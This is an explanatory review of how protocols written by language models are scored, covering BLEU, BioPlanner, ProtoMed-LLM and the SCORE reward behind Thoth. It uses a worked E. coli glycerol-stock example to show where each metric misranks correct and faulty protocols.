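# Scoring the correctness of laboratory protocols written by language models

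## What makes a laboratory protocol correct

A laboratory protocol is a set of written step-by-step instructions for an experiment, including the materials, quantities and conditions it needs. Biologists and chemists write protocols so that somebody else can repeat the work. Some fit on an index card, while *Using semantics for representing experimental protocols* mentions one for finding where proteins attach to DNA that has 90 steps, more than 30 reagents and 10 different devices.

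Language models now write laboratory protocols that usually look correct, but it takes more work to find out whether they are. Researchers have compared generated protocols with human-written ones, graded them against lists of criteria, asked experts or other models to judge them, checked whether the equipment could carry out the steps, and in a few cases tried them in a laboratory.

Scientists who are about to follow a protocol have the most obvious use for a correctness score. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting a published protocol to a new experiment as routine work, but a change to one step can upset later ones. People who build automated laboratories have more at stake, because a robot will not notice and correct a silly instruction as a scientist would. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that software which turns a faulty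 protocol straight into machine commands may produce valid code for a scientifically invalid experiment. People who evaluate models also want such scores. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from scientists' requests to AI systems, treats work on laboratory procedure as a distinct sub-field of evaluation. One of the benchmarks it lists, *BioProBench*, draws on 27,000 human-written protocols and reports that ten models showed high general comprehension but did markedly worse on tasks that demanded deep reasoning or exact quantities.

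### A frozen stock of *E. coli*

A small example makes the problem easier to see. Laboratories keep useful bacteria by freezing them in glycerol, a syrupy liquid. According to Addgene's *Creating Bacterial Glycerol Stocks for Long-term Storage of Plasmids*, the glycerol prevents damage to the cell membranes, and a stock kept at −80 °C is stable for years. (Addgene is a non-profit organisation that distributes plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can carry.) For a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a reference protocol, meaning the human-written version that graders take as the right answer, might read:

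1. Pick a single colony from the plate.
2. Inoculate 5 mL of LB broth with the colony.
3. Incubate overnight at 37 °C with shaking.
4. Mix 0.5 mL of the culture with 0.5 mL of 50% glycerol.
5. Freeze and store the tube at −80 °C.

A colony is a visible spot of bacteria descended from one cell, and LB is a standard nutrient broth.

Suppose a model writes three other versions. Version A keeps all five sentences and adds two before the glycerol step: "Centrifuge the culture for 5 minutes" and "Resuspend the cells in fresh LB broth". Version B copies the reference but omits the minus sign in the last line, so the tube is stored at 80 °C. Version C swaps the last two sentences, so the cells freeze before anyone adds glycerol.

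Version A is correct, though it may look like the odd one out. Salis Lab's *Storing Bacteria*, a research group's working protocol, includes the same extra steps of spinning the culture down, pouring off the old broth and resuspending the cells before adding glycerol. Versions B and C are wrong in different ways.

### Four claims in one word

A protocol may be called correct because its statements are true, meaning that each instruction, taken alone, names a suitable reagent, temperature or time. It may also be called correct because its steps are complete and in a workable order, or because it is executable, meaning that a person or machine could carry out every step with the stated materials and equipment. The most demanding standard is that the experiment gives the intended result, which here means a tube from which living bacteria will grow months later.

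| Version | Statements true | Complete, in workable order | Executable | Living stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A: spins and resuspends first | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: stores at 80 °C | no | yes | yes, with an oven | no |
| C: freezes before glycerol | yes | no | yes, awkwardly | damaged |

Each line of Version C is factually correct, but the steps are in the wrong order. A protocol can also have the right facts in the right order and still not be executable. The reference itself, for example, can't be completed in a school laboratory that has no −80 °C freezer. Even an executable protocol can fail to produce the intended result. Laboratories commonly add the antibiotic ampicillin to the broth when their bacteria carry a resistance gene, and a protocol with this instruction is still easy to perform. Whether the instruction is correct depends on the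 strain, because a colony without the resistance gene won't grow in the broth, leaving nothing to freeze.

A protocol can meet one of the four claims without meeting those before it. Version B fails on truth, but it can still be carried out, because an oven can hold a tube at 80 °C. Whether a protocol appears to succeed can also depend on what a scientist measures and when. Some of the unprotected cells in version C would probably survive, so a scientist who checked the tube the next morning might see colonies and call the protocol a success.

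Published scoring schemes break correctness into different parts. *From Intention to Implementation* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) covers only computational experiments, where a program can attempt the steps. It grades the text on completeness, detail, correctness, logic and structure, and separately reports how often the steps ran, which averaged 63% over eight research objectives. The scheme for *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), a robotic biology system, adds five dimensions into a total out of 100, and domain experts confirm the scores. A summed score can stay high despite a serious error. One of the five dimensions starts at 30 points and loses 1, 2 or 4 for each defect, so if graders recorded a missing minus sign there and found nothing else wrong, the protocol would keep at least 96 points even though the error would kill the bacteria.

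### Why the right answer is hard to recognise

A single task can have many correct protocols. To make bacterial glycerol stocks, Addgene mixes equal volumes of culture and 50% glycerol, for a final concentration of 25%, but states that nobody knows the optimal concentration and that most laboratories use 15 to 25%. The Wang Lab at San José State University uses 0.75 mL of culture and 0.25 mL of 60% glycerol, for a final concentration of 15%. Markelz Lab's *Preparing Glycerol Stocks* also uses 15%, and calls for plunging each tube into liquid nitrogen before it goes into the freezer. Provost & Wallert Research's *Bacterial Glycerol Stock Protocol* (2018) notes that scientists often freeze the tube more slowly, in a closed Styrofoam box for 24 hours, to control the freezing rate. A grader who penalizes every departure from one reference protocol will therefore penalize many common practices.

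One small detail can ruin a protocol that looks right. Provost and Wallert specify −80 °C only and warn that the cells will otherwise die. Li and colleagues built test cases for their software on this principle. In one, they change an incubation from 37 °C to 4 °C and leave the rest of the protocol alone, so that it still reads plausibly. A scoring method therefore has to accept differences such as liquid nitrogen or a Styrofoam box but reject a missing minus sign. This takes some knowledge of what each step is for, because no rule about the size of the difference can separate acceptable changes from harmful ones.

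Correctness is also hard to judge because protocols for the same technique differ in their level of detail. Addgene's help page has three lines, the last of which is "Create a Glycerol Stock and Store at -80 °C". The Wang Lab's version spans three days and begins by having the reader enter the plasmid in a shared spreadsheet. The three-line version is complete enough for a trained microbiologist but far too incomplete for a robot. *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski et al., 2023) gives this variation and the sensitivity to tiny details as the two reasons why protocols are difficult to evaluate.

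The human-written reference can have gaps too. Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho (2018), in *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*, analysed 530 published and unpublished protocols and observed that they are often incomplete. They quote an instruction to store samples "at room temperature until sample digestion" and ask how many degrees that is and how long the digestion takes. They propose a checklist of 17 kinds of information that a protocol should contain wherever they apply. Such a checklist helps with completeness but does little to ensure that the information is true. Version B, for example, would satisfy a requirement to state a storage temperature.

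Readers also correct small errors without noticing. Addgene and Salis Lab both tell the reader not to let the stock "unthaw", which literally means the opposite of what they intend, but anyone is unlikely to ruin a tube because of it. A tired postdoc might likewise read "Freeze at 80 °C" and use the −80 °C freezer out of habit. It is therefore hard to judge how severe an error is without specifying who or what will follow the protocol.

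### What word overlap measures

The cheapest way to score a protocol is to count how many words it shares with a reference. The best-known measure of this type is BLEU, which researchers devised in 2002 for grading machine translation. A program takes every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the new text and finds what share of each also occurs in the reference. Calling those shares p₁ to p₄, the usual form of the score is their geometric mean:

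BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A text shorter than the reference receives a penalty, and a word counts as a match at most as many times as it appears in the reference. Identical texts score 1.

The frozen stock example is short enough to calculate BLEU by hand. Without full stops, and with each number and each unit counted as a word, the reference has 43 words. Version B matches it on 42 of 43 single words, 40 of 42 pairs, 39 of 41 triples and 38 of 40 runs of four, which gives a BLEU of 0.96. Version C has the same words as the reference and differs only in the runs that cross from one sentence to the next. It matches on 40 of 42 pairs, 37 of 41 triples and 34 of 40 runs of four, and scores 0.92. Version A, the good one, has 13 extra words that match nothing in the reference. It matches on 43 of 56 single words, 41 of 55 pairs, 39 of 54 triples and 37 of 53 runs of four, and scores 0.73.

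The measure therefore ranks the protocol that kills the bacteria first. If the scoring program strips out punctuation before it counts, it could also remove the minus sign from the reference, and version B would then score a perfect 1. This example shows that the measure cannot distinguish a harmless addition from a fatal deletion. It proves little about averages over thousands of protocols, where a model that knows more biology will tend to share more words with the reference. Luo and colleagues similarly object that BLEU and ROUGE, a related overlap measure, ignore technical completeness and correctness. They add that a new research question has no reference text to compare with.

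*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards for training Thoth, a model that writes biology protocols. One training run rewarded word overlap, using scores on BLEU, ROUGE and a third text-similarity measure. The other used the paper's own reward, which compares the actions, their order and their details with those of a reference. The overlap reward produced a slightly higher BLEU (45.5 against 43.6, on a scale of 100) but a lower score on one measure of step order (52.4 against 73.3). The comparison somewhat favors the paper's own reward, because the order score comes from the same scheme. Even so, the model trained on overlap shared more words with the reference and ordered its steps worse, as one would expect from version C.

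The evaluation for *ProtoAct* (2026), a system for turning protocols into robot actions, still applies BLEU to parameters, the values a step depends on, such as a temperature or a volume. It checks the actions and their order separately, so it relies less on BLEU. But BLEU is an awkward measure for values. If the storage temperature is written as two words, "−80" and "°C", a text that omits the minus sign still matches one of them, while "minus eighty degrees" matches neither.

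### When two graders disagree

If counting words can't establish whether a protocol is correct, an expert or a model judge (a language model that grades text) has to read it and decide. Another grader might give a different verdict, even if both are careful. A grader who judges by the result will pass version A, while one who requires exactly the steps in the reference will fail it.

The raw rate of agreement is a poor guide, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they read. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula:

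kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For a pass-or-fail verdict, *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* defines chance agreement as the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates.

Suppose that two graders read the same 100 protocols, that each passes 90, and that they agree on 84. Their agreement rate of 84% is barely above chance, because two people who passed 90% of protocols at random would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for an expected agreement of 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Both graders pass 82 protocols and both fail 2, and each fails 8 that the other passes. Of the 18 protocols that at least one grader fails, both fail only 2, which is worrying if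 the graders are meant to catch faulty protocols.

The main criticism of kappa applies to protocols. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that agreement can be high and kappa low when most cases fall into one class. The graders may both be passing most protocols because most are good, and kappa gives them no credit for recognizing this. If each grader had passed 50 of the 100 protocols and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.68. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions against comparing kappa values across studies. Graders who agree equally often can produce a kappa of 0.11 on a batch of mostly good protocols and 0.68 on an evenly mixed batch, so pass rates should be reported alongside kappa.

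## BioPlanner: matching a protocol to a list of functions

Word overlap fails largely because the same instruction can be worded in many ways in free text. BioPlanner, which O'Donoghue and colleagues released in October 2023, avoids this problem by having the model write its protocol as pseudocode, which is text laid out like a computer program but not meant to be run. The model may use only a given list of pseudofunctions, which are named laboratory actions with arguments, such as Incubate(temperature, time). A program can then compare the model's function calls with a reference.

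At the time, a scientist usually had to read a model's protocol to judge whether it was good. O'Donoghue and colleagues believed that theirs was the first automatic evaluation of language models on open-ended scientific problems, and *K-Bench* puts it first in its list of tests of laboratory procedure. A similar idea had already been used in chemistry. In *Inferring experimental procedures from text-based representations of chemical reactions*, Vaucher, Schwaller and colleagues (2021) trained models to turn a chemical equation into a list of actions such as Add, Stir and Filter, and scored each list by the number of edits needed to match the procedure in a patent.

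### Making the answer key

The protocols came from Protocols.io, a website where scientists share methods, which then held over 9,000 public entries. An automatic filter removed protocols with no description, fewer than three steps, or tables, images or linked files that a text-only model could not handle. The team then manually removed those unrelated to biology or too badly written to repeat. The resulting dataset, BioProt, has 100 protocols with an average of 12.5 steps.

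GPT-4, acting as the teacher, receives the whole protocol, defines a set of pseudofunctions sufficient to carry it out, and rewrites the steps as calls to those functions. A program sends the result back to GPT-4 if it isn't valid Python, if a function has no arguments, or if a number has no unit. GPT-4 then checks its own work for errors and omissions. A typical protocol yields about 10 functions and 17 lines of pseudocode.

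A laboratory scientist reviewed the results line by line, checking that the original protocol made sense, that its title and description would let a competent scientist attempt the experiment without seeing the steps, and that the pseudocode was accurate. Of the 100 protocols, 59 needed no edits, 24 needed one to three edited lines, and 17 needed more. The edited files averaged 11.8 edits, so those 17 must have averaged at least 24, perhaps because the same fault recurred on many lines. The most common fault was a missing unit, which a competent scientist could usually fill in. More seriously, GPT-4 sometimes left out details of a long technical step or failed to explain what a buffer contained.

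The model under test, called the student, must reconstruct the pseudocode from the title, a short description and the list of functions, without being given the steps. This is much harder than the teacher's task of translating an existing protocol into pseudocode, so GPT-4 can reasonably be used to write the reference answers even when it is also the model under test.

### The scores

Precision is the share of the student's function calls that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's calls that the student makes. Repeated calls count separately. Neither number depends on the order of the steps, so BioPlanner adds the Levenshtein distance, which originally measured the smallest number of letters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. Here each function call takes the place of a letter, and the program divides by the length of the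 reference:

normalised distance = edits needed / number of calls in the reference

A perfect match scores 0 and a blank page scores exactly 1. A student that writes many surplus calls can score above 1.

A program scores arguments separately, and only in calls where the student chose the right function. It computes precision and recall for the argument names, to check, for example, whether the student gave a time at all, and then compares the argument values using BLEU and SciBERTScore. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, converts each value into a vector, and SciBERTScore is the average cosine similarity between the student's vectors and the reference's.

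One of the paper's examples is a protocol for concentrating DNA with salt and alcohol. The reference has eight calls. The student's answer has the same eight in the same order, but inserts four more that add ethanol again, mix, spin, and pour off the liquid. These four make up a wash, which many laboratories include to remove leftover salt. By the definitions above, the answer has a recall of 100%, a precision of 67% and a distance of 4/8, or 0.5. The arguments have a similar problem. The original protocol calls for two to three volumes of ethanol, which the teacher recorded as 2. The student wrote 2.5, which is within the original range but doesn't match the answer key.

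### Scoring the frozen stock

The reference protocol for freezing *E. coli* translates into five calls:

- Pick(source = "plate")
- Inoculate(medium = "LB broth", volume = "5 mL")
- Incubate(temperature = "37 °C", time = "overnight", shaking = "yes")
- Mix(culture = "0.5 mL", glycerol = "0.5 mL of 50%")
- Freeze(temperature = "−80 °C")

A student in BioPlanner could not write version A, the correct one that spins the cells down and resuspends them, because the teacher's list would contain only these five functions and the instructions forbid any others. The figures here are based on a hypothetical list that also includes Centrifuge and Resuspend.

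| Version | Correct? | Precision | Recall | Edits needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: spins and resuspends first | yes | 71% | 100% | 2 deletions | 0.4 |
| B: stores at 80 °C | no | 100% | 100% | none | 0 |
| C: freezes before glycerol | no | 100% | 100% | 2 replacements | 0.4 |

Version A, the only correct one, has the same Levenshtein distance as version C, in which the cells freeze unprotected, while version B gets a perfect score. Version A also ranks last on precision. A common variant of the Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two neighbours as a single edit, and with that variant version C would score 0.2, better than version A.

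Version B's missing minus sign can affect only the argument scores, where the temperature is one of nine values. If SciBERT gave "80 °C" and "−80 °C" a similarity of 90 out of 100, the protocol's average would drop from 100 to 98.9. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored between about 82 and 83 on this measure when they wrote full protocols, so the score would not distinguish an error that kills every cell in the tube from harmless differences in wording.

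### What the models scored

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and their results are now more useful as evidence about the scoring than about what models can do. On full protocols, both had a precision of 92 to 93% and a recall of 86 to 91%. The list makes high scores easier to get because it contains the functions that the reference needs. A student that knew no biology could get full precision by calling every function once, as long as the reference uses them all. The order of the list helps even more, since the teacher tends to define functions in the order it will use them. In the DNA example, a student could get a perfect distance of 0 by copying the list from top to bottom.

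O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore also ran the test with the list shuffled. GPT-4's distance rose from 0.40 to 0.72 and GPT-3.5's from 0.50 to 0.95, while precision hardly changed. GPT-3.5 still chose mostly the right functions, but its distance was little better than an empty answer would have scored. GPT-4 looks clearly better at ordering steps, but its shuffled score varied widely over five runs (a standard deviation of 0.31), so the size of its lead is uncertain.

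Models that write too little also tend to get better distances, because leaving out a call counts as one edit, whereas putting it in the wrong place can count as two. Llama 2, a small open model that the paper tested in an appendix, made only 45% of the reference's calls when the list was in random order, against 88% for GPT-4. Yet its distance of 0.63 was better than GPT-4's.

In an easier task, the student model is given a partly finished protocol and has to choose the next function. GPT-4 chose correctly 57% of the time when the list of functions was shuffled. An undergraduate in biomedical sciences, with internet access and unlimited time, got 55% right on 32 of these questions. This is only one person's score, but it suggests that many steps have more than one reasonable next step, in which case even an expert might score well below 100%.

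The models did worst at function retrieval, in which the student must pick the right functions from a list that also includes functions from other protocols. GPT-4's precision and recall were both about 49% when the extra functions came from random protocols, and 33% and 39% when they came from the most similar ones. O'Donoghue and colleagues suspect that synonyms cause some of the errors. If the reference uses Mix and a similar protocol supplies MixSubstance, a student that picks MixSubstance gets no credit. This would explain why similar protocols made the task harder. Synonyms probably don't explain all the errors, because the undergraduate had a precision of 87.5% on 20 questions that also used functions from random protocols.

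The best evidence on how much a single reference distorts such scores comes from earlier work in chemistry. The main model of Vaucher and colleagues reproduced the reference exactly in only 3.6% of cases, and only about a quarter of its answers were at least 75% similar to it. They then showed a trained chemist 500 pairs of predicted and reference procedures without revealing which was which. The chemist judged 313 predictions and 299 references adequate. In 122 pairs, only the prediction was adequate. A model had extracted these references from patents and nobody had checked them line by line, so they were presumably worse than BioProt's. The experiment also relied on one chemist's opinion. Even so, a score based on edits would have marked down hundreds of procedures that this chemist accepted.

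### GPT-4 as the evaluator

O'Donoghue and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a judge. They gave it a protocol's description, the allowed functions, the reference pseudocode and a student's pseudocode, and asked which pseudocode matched the description better. GPT-4 chose the student's version in 36 to 44% of cases, depending on the student and the setting. If it had been unable to distinguish the two, the figure would have been about 50%.

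The paper gives two opposite readings of this result. The students' protocols may have been largely correct, so that GPT-4 had little basis for choosing between protocols, or many may have contained errors that GPT-4 missed. The question GPT-4 was asked is also a limited test of correctness, because a protocol can match a two-sentence description perfectly and still contain an error such as storing the tube at 80 °C. Model judges also have known biases, such as favoring longer answers.

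BioPlanner does not include a control experiment that could separate the two readings. The team could have planted known errors in some of the reference protocols and asked GPT-4 to choose between the intact and damaged versions. A high success rate would have made the 44% look favorable to the student models.

The judge's preferences also fit poorly with the order scores. Shuffling the function list nearly doubled GPT-3.5's distance from the reference, yet GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's protocols slightly more often after the shuffle (41%) than before it (36%). With 100 protocols, a five-point difference could easily be chance. But if the greater distance reflects a real decline in quality, a competent judge should have preferred GPT-3.5's protocols less often after the shuffle, so at least one of the two methods seems to miss something important about the protocols.

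### One hour in the freezer

To test whether pseudocode could lead to a working experiment, the team built an agent by giving GPT-4 a tool for searching BioProt. They asked it for a protocol to grow a single colony of *E. coli* overnight and make a glycerol stock. The agent found two relevant protocols, which supplied eight functions, and GPT-4 wrote a new protocol using seven of them. It also wrote a protocol for growing *Symbiodinium*, a group of algae that live inside corals, and extracting their DNA. A scientist judged both protocols accurate and detailed enough to follow. The laboratory had no *Symbiodinium*, so the team carried out only the *E. coli* protocol.

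The protocol is almost the same as the reference for the frozen stock, with ampicillin added to the broth. Its function calls contain bare numbers, with the units in comments beside them. The 50% glycerol concentration also appears only in a comment. A human reader can easily follow this, but a program that compares functions and arguments would miss the concentration.

A biologist followed the instructions, then waited an hour before thawing the cells and spreading them on nutrient agar. Ten hours later, bacteria were growing on the plate, while a control plate without *E. coli* stayed empty. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that this "shows the LLM-generated protocol was correct".

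The test does support part of that conclusion. A person could carry out every step, the bacteria grew in the broth, and some survived the freezer. The test would also have caught version B, because an hour at 80 °C would kill *E. coli*. In this respect it is better than the Levenshtein distance.

The growth is weak evidence about long-term storage, however, because a glycerol stock has to last for months or years, and this test lasted an hour. The empty control plate makes contamination an unlikely source of the growth, but it doesn't show whether the glycerol helped. To test that, the biologist would have needed a second tube of the same culture, frozen without glycerol, and a count of living cells before and after freezing.

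Counting matters because an overnight culture contains roughly a billion cells per millilitre. Even if 99.9% of the cells in the stock had died, a tenth of a millilitre would have contained about 50,000 living ones, easily enough to cover a plate. Version C might well have passed the same test. Thawing a tube every few months would have been slow but cheap.

The experiment also can't validate BioPlanner's scores. The new protocol had no reference to compare it with, so it received no precision, recall or distance scores, and a single success can't show whether protocols with better scores work more often. Testing that would require running protocols with a range of scores.

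### A fixed list and a model judge

In *ProtoMed-LLM* (2024), first titled *ProtocoLLM*, Yi, Lim and Yoon kept the use of pseudocode but changed nearly everything else. They objected that BioPlanner's teacher model invents new names for the same action in every protocol, that high scores on automatic measures don't guarantee a protocol people would consider good, and that these measures still require manual work. They also argued that biologists use a limited set of actions, so one list could serve for all protocols.

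Their list has 17 entries. Ten are basic actions such as Transfer, Centrifuge, Vortex and Wait, and four stand for longer routines (PCR, Gel, Culture and Dilute). The other three are labels for text that fits no action, text that is too unclear to classify and text that is not in English. Neither Mix nor MixSubstance is on the list, so the choice between them no longer arises.

The frozen stock example shows the limits of a fixed list of functions. Picking a colony and inoculating the broth both become Transfer, so comparing function names would not reveal that a protocol did them in the wrong order. The overnight incubation could be written as Culture, or as SetTemp followed by Wait, and an edit distance would treat these as different although they describe the same step. The list has no entry for freezing or storage, which would probably become SetTemp. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that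 the list may be incomplete and that some basic actions were labelled as no action.

In place of a scientist's answer key, GPT-4 writes pseudocode from the protocol, and the model under test does the same. Llama-3 then grades the tested model's version against GPT-4's using a method called LLAM-EVAL. The grades run from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Four of these (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance) come from a method for grading summaries, and the paper adds precision, here meaning exact wording, and coverage. For each criterion, the program takes the probability that Llama-3 assigns to each grade and computes a weighted average:

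score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

A judge that gives a 70% probability to grade 4 and 30% to grade 5 therefore produces a score of 4.3.

A judge that reads the whole text could in principle detect a missing minus sign, which a comparison of function names cannot. But version A might still get an unfairly low score, because the relevance criterion penalises "redundancies and excess information" and the two extra steps might count as both.

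To choose a judge, Yi and colleagues asked each candidate model to write pseudocode and then grade it against an identical copy, assuming the grade should be close to 5. They chose Llama-3, which gave 5.00 on every criterion, while GPT-4 gave 4.98 or 4.99. A judge that gave everything a 5 would have done just as well. The test shows that Llama-3 can recognise identical texts, but not that it can tell which differences matter, as a judge must. The paper offers no comparison with human graders that would test this.

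With GPT-4's pseudocode as the standard, GPT-4o averaged 4.06, Cohere's larger model averaged 3.94, and the smallest Llama-3 model came last at 2.33. When Llama-3 graded against the original protocol instead, Cohere's model averaged 4.50, GPT-4 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.46. Part of the earlier gap may therefore have come from how closely each model's style resembled GPT-4's. The fixed list of functions didn't raise the judge's scores either. Nearly every model scored higher when it could choose its own function names, and Gemini 1.5 rose from 3.05 to 4.11.

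These scores measure a different ability from the one BioPlanner measures. The tested model receives the complete steps and only has to translate them into pseudocode, so it could do well without being able to plan an experiment. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4's version may be wrong, that criteria designed for summaries may not suit protocols, and that an experiment can fail because of the equipment or the person running it, even if the pseudocode is right.

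### Function lists since 2025

Later systems have mostly kept fixed lists, largely because a robot needs one anyway. *ProtoAct* uses 30 basic actions and replaces GPT-4's answer key with human annotations of 22 cell-culture protocols, which contain 962 function calls. Two of the protocols serve as examples for the models and the other 20 as the test. Seven models identified the right actions with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.92 to 0.95, and their normalised Levenshtein distances ranged from 0.09 to 0.17. These results are far better than BioPlanner's, but the models were again given the full protocol. An average protocol has about 44 calls, so even the best distance of 0.09 means roughly four edits per protocol, and the distance does not measure whether any of them would ruin the cells.

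*ProtoAct* also records conditions that must hold before an action begins. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), a low-cost robotic system, does the same and adds criteria for deciding whether each action is complete. Such preconditions could help catch steps in the wrong order. For example, a Freeze function that required glycerol to already be in the tube would expose the error in version C without a reference protocol, provided that whoever wrote the condition knew what the glycerol was for.

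In *BioProAgent*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the order score itself. Their system writes instructions for 22 laboratory instruments. They measure order by the longest series of actions that appears in the same sequence in both protocols, ignoring anything in between. The score is twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the two protocols, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For the frozen stock, version A, the correct one, now scores slightly higher than version C (10/12, or 0.83, against 8/10, or 0.80), but version B still gets a perfect 1.

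To catch bad values, Liu and colleagues add a program that checks each instruction against the limits of the equipment, and a model judge that grades the parameters. GPT-4o, prompted directly, scored 0.995 for staying within the limits but only 0.295 for its parameters, which the paper attributes to simple, conservative code. A bad value can still fall within the limits. Version B has a tube of bacteria at 80 °C, and the listed range for incubation is 4 to 99 °C. All of these tests took place in simulation.

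*BioMARS 2.0*, from November 2026, still has a catalogue of 13 actions for its robot. But it uses its 100-point scheme, not function matching, to compare the 376 protocols that models wrote for its benchmark.

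## Thoth and BioProBench: aligning steps with a reference protocol

BioPlanner gives separate scores for the choice of functions, their order and their arguments. Step alignment combines these checks. A program pairs each step of the generated protocol with a step of the reference protocol, then compares what the two steps act on and under what conditions. Two teams released such methods in 2025, and both papers appeared at major machine-learning conferences in 2026. Sun and colleagues devised a detailed scoring rule called SCORE and used it to train and test the protocol-writing model Thoth. *BioProBench* used a simpler rule, based on sentence similarity, to test ten general-purpose models.

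### Building the answer key

Thoth was trained on SciRecipe, a dataset that Sun and colleagues built from sites such as Nature Protocols, Bio-protocol and Protocols.io. They collected over 23,000 protocols and kept about 12,000, covering 27 subfields of biology. Grok 4 restructured protocols whose layout was too irregular for simple parsing rules. GPT-5 Chat then wrote questions and answers based on the protocols, so the reference steps are a model's condensed version of what a human wrote. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the questions and answers, and doctoral students checked the results.

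The questions cover eight kinds of task, including summarizing a procedure, planning one, fixing a failed experiment and scaling a recipe down. A separate test set, SciRecipe-Eval, has about 600 questions based on 400 other protocols.

An answer must have four parts: the model's reasoning, an outline that a program can read, the same steps in ordinary sentences, and safety notes. Each step of the outline has exactly one action, a list of objects and a list of parameters. For example, the fourth step of the frozen stock protocol would have the action "mix", the objects "culture" and "glycerol", and the two volumes and the concentration as parameters. As in BioPlanner, the model picks its actions from a given list. If the reference has four or more actions, the list used in testing also includes one to four randomly chosen actions that don't belong.

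### How SCORE works

The total is a product, so a zero anywhere outside the brackets makes the whole score zero:

SCORE = format gate × consistency gate × count term × (order + detail)

The format gate is 1 if all four parts are present in the right order and a program can read the outline, and 0 otherwise. The consistency gate requires the outline and the written protocol to have the same number of steps, and each written step to contain at least 95% of the terms in its outline entry. An entry usually has far fewer than 20 terms, so a single missing term is enough to fail. This gate catches a model that writes instructions that differ from its outline, but not one that makes a factual error, because a model that writes a wrong storage temperature of 80 °C in the outline will probably repeat it in the steps.

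(One equation in the appendix defines the consistency gate by the number of steps in the reference. Taken literally, it would give zero to every protocol that is longer or shorter than the reference, and the count term would have no purpose. The surrounding text and the paper's examples support the reading given here.)

The count term depends on d, the difference between the number of steps in the two protocols, and on a limit M, which is 60% of the reference's step count, rounded down, but at least 1:

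count term = cos(90° × d / M) if d is less than M, otherwise 0

The program also penalizes wordy steps. If the steps average more than 30 words, it divides the count term by that average. The paper describes this as a proportional reduction, but under the printed formula an average of 30 words brings no penalty, while an average of 31 divides the score by 31.

The strict order test gives 1 if the two lists of actions are identical or if deleting actions from one produces the other, and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues argue that scientists may repeat or omit some steps, but that a protocol in the wrong order is invalid however similar its text. That is often true, though a scientist can usually prepare two solutions in either order, and leaving out a step can ruin the experiment.

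The program matches steps between the two protocols before it compares their details. The paper's example is a protocol for preparing a cell extract to measure the activity of the enzyme aconitase. The reference has four actions: harvest the cells, lyse them (break them open), centrifuge the result, and quantify the protein. The model's answer has five: harvest, centrifuge, lyse, stain, and quantify.

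The program goes through the model's actions in order and matches each one to the first identical action in the reference that comes after the previous match. Harvest matches the first step of the reference, and centrifuge matches the third. Lyse remains unmatched because it is the second step of the reference, which the program has already passed. Stain matches nothing, and quantify matches the fourth step. This gives three pairs of step numbers, with the model's step first: (1, 1), (2, 3) and (5, 4).

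This method is fast, but one early match can block several later ones. In another of the paper's examples, the answer is harvest, quantify, lyse, centrifuge. Quantify matches the last step of the reference, which leaves no later step for lyse and centrifuge to match, even though they are in the right order relative to each other.

For each pair, the program then computes three numbers:

objects = objects in both steps / objects in either step

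parameters = word pieces in both steps / word pieces in either step

position = 1 − (|i − j| / D)^1.5

Here i and j are the positions of the two steps and D is the number of steps in the reference. Objects with different names can earn some credit if parts of their names match. Parameters count only if the object score is at least 0.5, since the right temperature is of little use if the step heats the wrong thing. If neither step has parameters, the parameter score is 1, and if only one has them, it is 0. The detail score is the average, over all matched pairs, of

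position × (objects + ½ × parameters)

A perfect protocol gets 1 for order and 1.5 for detail, or 2.5 in total. Thoth's default training setup uses a reward scale from 0 to 1, which does not change how protocols rank.

Because the average covers only matched pairs, an unmatched step does not lower the detail score. The five-step answer above can score at most 0.97, since it fails the order test and is one step too long. Another answer in the same figure skips the centrifuge and has the reader boil and dry the cells where the reference uses a cold buffer. Boiling would destroy the enzyme that the experiment is meant to measure. By the formulas, this answer still scores at least 1.1, because its three actions are in the right order and two of its three objects match.

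### Scoring the frozen stock

The table assumes that every version of the frozen stock protocol passes both gates and that "centrifuge" and "resuspend" are again on the list of allowed actions. It adds a fourth version, D, which leaves out the glycerol step.

| Version | Correct? | Count term | Order | Detail | SCORE (of 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | yes | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| A: spins and resuspends first | yes | 0.50 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
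| B: stores at 80 °C | no | 1 | 1 | at least 1.40 | at least 2.40 |
| C: freezes before glycerol | no | 1 | 0 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| D: no glycerol | no | 0.87 | 1 | 1.47 | 2.14 |

Version A, the only correct alternative, ranks last. It passes the order test because deleting its two extra steps gives the reference. But the limit M is 3 for a five-step reference, so two extra steps give a count term of cos(60°) = 0.5, which halves the score. One more harmless step, such as "Label the tube", would reduce the score to zero.

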